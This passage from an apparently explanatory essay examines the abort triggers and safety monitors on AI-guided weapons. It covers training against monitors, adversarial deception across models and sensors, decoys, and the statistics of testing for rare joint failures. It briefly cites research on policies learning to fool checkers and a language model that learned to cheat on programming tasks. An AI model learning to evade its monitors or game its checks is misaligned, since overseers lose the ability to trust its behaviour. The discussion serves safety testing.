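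The developer also has to decide whether the trigger should operate during training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play the game Snake, some of them with a "shield" that blocked dangerous moves. When the shield was later removed, those agents played less safely than agents that had never had one, even if they had lost 100 points for each blocked move. A policy that trains with an active trigger may come to depend on it in the same way, which would make the trigger's misses more dangerous.

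Developers can instead switch the trigger off during training and have the simulator penalise every wrong attack, whether or not the trigger would have stopped it. This removes the incentive to find the trigger's blind spots. But it depends on the simulated tractors and civilians looking realistic, and the miss rate may still rise, as it did for the robot arm.

Developers could also hold back a second trigger from training and use it for evaluation. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) propose scoring attempts twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a panel of checkers the policy has never encountered. If the panel rejects many of the attempts the training checker passed, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task. They also point out that a statistical guarantee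 for a failure detector weakens once developers train the policy against it, because the policy then produces different failures from those used to calibrate the detector.

MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical argument for keeping a test out of training. The argument is about AI systems with the wrong goals, but it can be restated for weapons. Suppose only 10% of trained policies are safe, and a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. If the developer uses the test only after training, half of the policies that pass are safe. If the developer trains against the test until a policy passes, the share of passing policies that are safe probably stays near 10%, because training may only teach unsafe policies to pass.

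The drawback is retraining. With these numbers, only 18% of policies pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes, and that one still has an even chance of being unsafe. A second trigger also needs its own sensor data and labels. If it works well, a commander may reasonably ask why it isn't on the weapon.

An abort trigger held out of training can still become less informative. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes a small study of one language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Training it to avoid one monitor sometimes weakened others that were not used in the training. Frequent checks against a held-out monitor are also risky, because developers who keep adjusting the policy until it passes are in effect training on that monitor.

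The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting training influence its models' written reasoning, which it had meant to reserve for monitoring. OpenAI disclosed similar lapses but found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models.

Some researchers think a strict ban on training against monitors goes too far. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that all training for good behaviour relies on some imperfect measure of it, so developers should decide which measures to train on and which to keep out of training. For a weapon, this could mean training on the onboard trigger, accepting that its miss rate will rise, and remeasuring that rate after every update, using records of what was actually in each scene.

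### Deception that carries over between models

An opponent can search for the trigger's blind spots too, and can then recreate the conditions that cause them. Suppose the trigger misses 5% of wrong attacks in ordinary conditions. If an opponent sets up one in five wrong attacks so that the trigger always misses them, the overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

Reliability figures that assume random errors don't hold when an opponent corrupts the monitor's inputs. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, observes that existing guarantees for monitored systems assume the monitor's errors are either zero or random. Ferreira and colleagues warn that inputs designed to deceive a model are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, so a safety case needs protection aimed specifically at such inputs.

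A second model gives less protection than one might hope. Szegedy and colleagues subtly altered pictures to fool one network, and these often fooled other networks too, including some with a different design or training data. An opponent may therefore be able to develop attacks using a similar model, without access to the one in the weapon.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that images designed to fool one model often fooled a second, but seldom made it choose the wrong label the deceiver wanted, at least with the methods then in use. They also developed a method that carried the chosen label over more often. As with accidental errors, if the second model chooses a different wrong label, a trigger that checks for the target class can still stop the attack, but a civilian detector still misses the civilian.

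The same deception can also fool different kinds of sensors. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects that self-driving cars' perception systems failed to detect more than 90% of the time, even with a camera and a lidar together. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues hid people from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time in most of their tests. The car study assumed that the attacker knew the models in detail. An opponent in a war may not have that knowledge, but might gain it from weapons that are captured after failing to explode, as Russian drones were in Ukraine.

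### Decoys and disguises

Armies deceived sensors long before they faced neural networks. Serbian forces put out dummy tanks during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. In August 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. If people reviewed the drone video, they made the same mistake software would have, because good decoys are built to fool people too.

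A decoy of this kind provokes a wrong attack. The defender wants the weapon to mistake the decoy for a permitted target and wants no abort trigger to fire. Often the only loss is a missile, but the blast can kill people nearby. Gallego fears that an opponent might want such deaths.

A disguise is meant to cause a false abort or prevent the attack from starting. Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise it as a plane. Disguising a tank as a bus would work in a similar way. The laws of war allow decoys and camouflage, but they forbid soldiers from pretending to be civilians in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

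When any channel can stop an attack, adding channels makes it harder for an opponent to provoke a wrong attack but easier to provoke a false abort. Suppose a trick of either kind fools a camera 60% of the time, a thermal imager 30% and a radar 10%, independently. A trick meant to provoke a wrong attack has to fool all three, which happens about 2% of the time, while one meant to provoke a false abort has to fool only one, which happens about 75% of the time.

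| Sensors that can each stop the attack | Chance of provoking a wrong attack | Chance of provoking a false abort |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 60% | 60% |
| Camera and thermal imager | 18% | 72% |
| Camera, thermal imager and radar | 1.8% | 75% |

Extra sensors therefore protect people near a decoy much better than they protect the mission. A force that loses too many attacks to disguises may be tempted to require two sensors to agree before an abort, which makes decoys effective again. The same pressure makes sanctuaries created by jamming hard to tolerate. The low figures in the middle column also hold only if the trick fools each sensor independently, which would not be true of a decoy built to fool all three.

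### What each added sensor costs an opponent

Supporters of separate sensors reply that opponents have limited time and money. A plywood tank may fool a camera, but it needs a heater to fool a thermal imager and metal parts to fool a radar. Each addition takes work, makes the decoy harder to move, and gives the builder another chance to make a mistake.

Prices offer some evidence that deceiving more sensors costs more. In 2023, a Ukrainian manufacturer told CNN that a plywood copy of an M777 howitzer cost less than $1,000 to make. Around the same time, the Czech company Inflatech was selling inflatable decoys that also imitate heat and radar signatures for roughly $10,000 to $100,000. The products and makers differ, so the gap doesn't measure the cost of deceiving one more sensor.

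A single camera can be easy to deceive. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot that engineers had spent six days training to detect them. All eight reached it undetected. Two hid under a cardboard box, and others somersaulted across the ground. A thermal imager would probably have registered the somersaulting Marines' body heat, but its model would still have had to recognise them as people.

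The reply is weaker if a decoy protects something valuable. A $50,000 decoy is well worth buying if it draws a cruise missile away from a rocket launcher worth several million dollars, and an army can use the same design hundreds of times. Against a swarm of $1,000 drones, the decoy is worth buying only if the drones would otherwise have destroyed something expensive. Added sensors may therefore deter elaborate deception around ordinary trucks and trenches better than around air defences and headquarters.

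No public experiment appears to have measured how the time or money an opponent needs to deceive a military target recogniser changes as designers add sensors. The car experiments come closest, showing that one object can defeat two sensors at once. A useful test would give a team a fixed budget and a captured weapon to study, then count the wrong attacks and false aborts the team causes with each set of sensors.

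## What testing can show about rare joint failures

Training and deception can both raise the conditional miss rate, so a commander needs an up-to-date measurement of it before relying on an abort trigger. But joint failures may be so rare that none occurs in months of test flights. How much a test record with no joint failures proves depends on the number of trials and which cases the testers choose.

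### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon makes an unstopped wrong attack with probability p. The chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/p. So if testers see no failures in n trials, they can rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that unstopped wrong attacks occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements, testers need:

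3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 clean trials

A test range that flew 40 attacks a day, 250 days a year, would need three years to complete 30,000 trials. If one wrong attack went unstopped, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

The weapon also has to fail much less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly the target of 1 in 10,000 engagements, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. For an even chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000.

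Car makers have a far harder task because fatal crashes are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* estimates that directly proving a system perceives better than a human would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Thirty thousand flights are modest by comparison, but a target of 1 in a million engagements would require 3 million flights.

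Berk and colleagues show that a weapon that passes a test at "95% confidence" can have well below a 95% chance of meeting the safety target. Suppose only a fifth of the designs tested meet the target, and the test passes half of those and 5% of the rest. Then nearly 30% of the designs that pass don't meet it.

The rule also assumes that the trials contain the same mix of scenes as the weapon's actual missions. Thirty thousand flights over an empty desert would provide very little evidence about how the weapon behaves in a town.

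### Testing only the policy's mistakes

If the policy gets 1% of attacks wrong, about 29,700 of the 30,000 flights are permitted attacks. These can reveal false aborts but not whether the trigger stops wrong attacks. It is cheaper to measure the policy's error rate and the trigger's miss rate on wrong attacks separately, then multiply them.

For the first factor, 3,000 ordinary flights with no more than 20 wrong attacks would show that the policy errs less than 1% of the time. For the second, testers collect or create 300 cases in which the policy is already wrong and record whether the trigger fires. If it fires in all 300, the rule of three puts the conditional miss rate at no more than about 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint failure rate of no more than about 1 in 10,000, after 3,300 trials instead of 30,000. At 40 flights a day, that takes about four months. Each limit has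 a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the product is at least 90% rather than 95%. Somewhat longer tests would raise it to at least 95%.

If testers wait for the policy to make 300 mistakes by itself, they will need about 30,000 flights and save nothing. They have to look for mistakes or provoke them, for example by staging scenes that confuse the classifier. They can also test a new trigger on recordings of earlier mistakes, if the drone recorded data from every sensor the trigger uses.

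*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* shows that testers also save almost no testing by proving that the channels' errors are almost uncorrelated and then multiplying their separate failure rates. If each channel fails once in 100 trials, the correlation has to be no higher than about 0.01 for the multiplication to be roughly right, and proving that takes about 27,000 trials of both channels together.

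### When the created errors are too easy

The 300 cases are useful only if they resemble the mistakes the policy will make in war. The easiest way to create mistakes is to use software to add noise to the camera image or change the label from "tractor" to "tank". But if the trigger has its own thermal imager, it still receives an unaltered image of an ordinary tractor and will probably stop the attack. Testers who corrupt only the policy's channel are therefore assuming the independence they are trying to measure. Real smoke or a tractor with an unusual boom can mislead both channels.

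Suppose 70% of the policy's wrong attacks in war come from camera faults like those in the test, and the trigger misses 1% of these. The other 30% involve vehicles that resemble tanks in both channels, and the trigger misses 60% of them. The conditional miss rate is then:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187

The test indicated that the abort trigger would fail to stop at most 1% of wrong attacks, but the true figure is nearly 19%. If the policy is wrong in 1% of attacks, about 19 in 10,000 attacks would be wrong and unstopped, instead of at most 1.

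Testers can reduce this risk by using real vehicles, smoke and volunteers to cause perception mistakes, and by reporting the results for each cause separately. But each cause then needs its own 300 cases without a joint failure to support an upper limit of 1% on the joint failure rate, so five causes would require 1,500 cases.

Testers can also compare the created mistakes with the 20 or so natural ones from the 3,000 ordinary flights. If the trigger caught all 300 created mistakes but missed 4 of the 20 natural ones, the created ones were almost certainly too easy. Catching all 20 would be much weaker evidence that the created mistakes were hard enough, because the trigger's miss rate for natural mistakes could still be as high as 14%.

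### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

Testers also have to weigh a trigger's misses against its false aborts. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with perfect perception.
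- Availability cost is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so their ratio shows how much of that hazard the monitor removes.

In an invented test of a civilian-presence trigger, the policy makes 1,000 attacks. Of these, 40 are wrong attacks with civilians near the target, and the other 960 are permitted. A cautious trigger stops 30 of the wrong attacks and 96 of the permitted ones. A hesitant trigger stops 10 wrong attacks and 5 permitted ones. Each attack counts equally.

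| Trigger (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 96.0% | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Hesitant | 96.5% | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Cautious | 89.4% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.096 |

Accuracy, the share of all attacks in which the trigger makes the right choice, is a poor guide because most attacks are permitted, so a trigger that never fires is right 96% of the time. The cautious trigger has the lowest accuracy, although it removes three quarters of the hazard. Whether this reduction is worth 96 lost attacks is a military and moral decision, but the three measures show the trade-off.

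The measures can also account for severity. Suppose each of the 30 wrong attacks that the cautious trigger stops would have endangered one person, and each of the 10 it misses endangers eight people. If hazard is measured by the number of people endangered, the trigger removes only 30 of 110, or 27%.

### Why good scores can hide bad outcomes

Guerin and colleagues found a similar problem in a driving simulator. A car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, while the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare and ten other effects. A monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or an object appeared too suddenly.

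Scored image by image, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 6.5%. The researchers then scored the same 53 simulations by whether the car hit anybody, and found that the monitor had prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. A single alert ended the drive in these simulations, so one early false alarm could make the car unavailable for the whole trip.

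A single false alarm can abort an attack. If a trigger gives a false alarm in 1% of images and the drone takes 100 images on its approach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, assuming errors are independent between images. Neighbouring images are similar, however, so false alarms tend to cluster and spoil fewer attacks than this. Testers can't work out how many attacks would be spoiled from the false alarm rate per image alone.

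In a third experiment, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. The monitor seemed to remove 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each possible landing area separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone came down. The monitor sometimes rejected a safe area and left the drone with a worse one. An abort trigger could do similar harm if it made a weapon with a live warhead crash in a town, so testers should follow the weapon until it is on the ground.

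Guerin and colleagues also warn that a monitor's results apply only to the model and conditions tested, which is another reason to repeat the measurement after every update.

### Finding the shared cause

A miss rate measures how often two channels fail together, but a designer also needs to know why. Testers can find out by changing one part of the system at a time.

Testers can begin by degrading each sensor separately. Suppose the policy uses a camera and the abort trigger uses a thermal imager. If testers cover the camera and the trigger stops detecting people, the two channels aren't independent. For example, the thermal model might search only the region where the camera has already found an object. Testers should also slow the clock, lower the voltage and overload the processor, since these faults can affect both channels through the electronics. They then need to expose both sensors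 to smoke or heavy rain at the same time, because a shared weakness to these conditions won't appear when only one sensor is degraded.

A second test keeps the sensor but replaces the trigger's model. Suppose the policy and the trigger fail together in 100 recorded scenes. Testers run the same recordings through a new trigger model trained on different pictures. If it catches 70 of the errors, the old model was responsible for most of the joint failures. In the other 30, the sensor may have recorded nothing useful, as with the person behind the van, or the pictures may be hard for both trigger models. Testers can show the recordings to people to help separate these causes. If people can spot the civilian, the information was there and the models failed to use it.

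Both tests require a record of what happened from a source other than the weapon. To test a geofence, for example, engineers could spoof the drone's satellite receiver while a ground radar tracked its real path. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), recommends investment in instruments of this kind. It calls for data from several sources so that analysts can reconstruct events, and for mobile receivers that record the radar, communications and jamming signals present during a test.

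### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Several of them would help testers find joint failures:

- Testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. It must include both familiar and out-of-distribution examples, and allow for erroneous inputs.
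- They must consider each model in the system and the combined outcomes of all the models.
- They must test the system against attempts to deceive its models or corrupt their training data.
- They must support the monitoring of systems in service, for example through automatic alerts or ways to disengage.

The manual also requires the program manager to give testers access to the training data. The testers could use the data to check whether the policy and the trigger learned from the same mislabelled pictures.

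However, the manual has no rule about joint or common-cause failures. It calls for accuracy, precision and recall, which are all averages over a test set, but not for the trigger's miss rate when the policy is wrong. The clause on combined outcomes would allow testers to measure that rate but doesn't require them to. One of the suggested techniques, differential testing, compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so it would miss a joint failure in which both models classify the tractor as a tank.

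According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals like this one set out what testers must do, and separate guidebooks explain how. A requirement to measure joint failures therefore belongs in the manual, and a method for measuring them would fit in a guidebook.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, until methods for testing it mature. It therefore covers a classifier trained on labelled pictures but not a policy that learned to avoid aborts through simulated rewards. This leaves out the kind of training most likely to teach a policy to exploit the trigger's blind spots.

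### What public test reports contain

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers systems from trucks to missile defences. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, it didn't have enough data for a full assessment. The annual report's introduction, executive summary and chapter on test resources don't mention failures that a weapon's perception shares with its safeguards.

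In the resources chapter, DOT&E asks for simulated ranges that can run the real hardware and software of autonomous systems, and for staff who can collect and analyse enough data to quantify the risk of AI-enabled systems. A military that still needs these probably can't yet measure a conditional miss rate routinely.

Staff shortages make this harder. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026. The operational test office has also shrunk, and it oversees fewer weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 90 of 173 programs were no longer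 on the test office's oversight list. Some had been cancelled or merged, but the test office decided that others no longer needed oversight. It is unclear when the programs came off the list, because the GAO dates the list of 173 to May 2025, while the test office still counted 173 at the end of September.

### Faster testing and rare coincidences

Three years of testing would delay a weapon that soldiers may need now. If the weapon would replace unguided artillery, more civilians could also die during the delay. By the time the tests ended, opponents would have new decoys and the developer would have a new policy, so the results would apply to a version of the weapon that nobody planned to use.

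The Pentagon regards modern test methods as crucial for getting weapons to troops faster, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). DOT&E wants to combine tests by contractors, developers and military users, which are now often separate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that safety rules for tests should reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. Because a drone carries no crew, testers could reasonably fly it more often and in riskier conditions than a piloted aircraft.

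A short test can easily miss a rare joint failure. Suppose 1 in 1,000 engagements ends in a wrong attack that the abort trigger fails to stop. The chance that 300 ordinary test flights reveal none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The weapon would probably pass with a perfect record and then make about 10 such attacks in its first 10,000 engagements. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a GAO warning that faster fielding could outpace the independent test office. The Pentagon's rules may not slow the process much, since NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes weapons projects that don't always follow the department's AI guidelines.

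A faster test program would lose much less information by dropping a few thousand routine flights over open desert than by dropping replays of the policy's mistakes. Replaying 300 mistakes after each update might take only hours, so dropping them would save little time, and it would leave the conditional miss rate unknown. Combining tests could also increase the evidence from each flight, provided that every test records what the policy and the trigger did and which version of each was on board.

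Developers who field the weapon early to learn from its use in war would get far more flights than a test range provides, but rarely a reliable record of what was on the ground. If the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank and the abort trigger doesn't fire, the weapon's own log may be the only evidence of what it hit, and the joint failure would be recorded as a successful strike.
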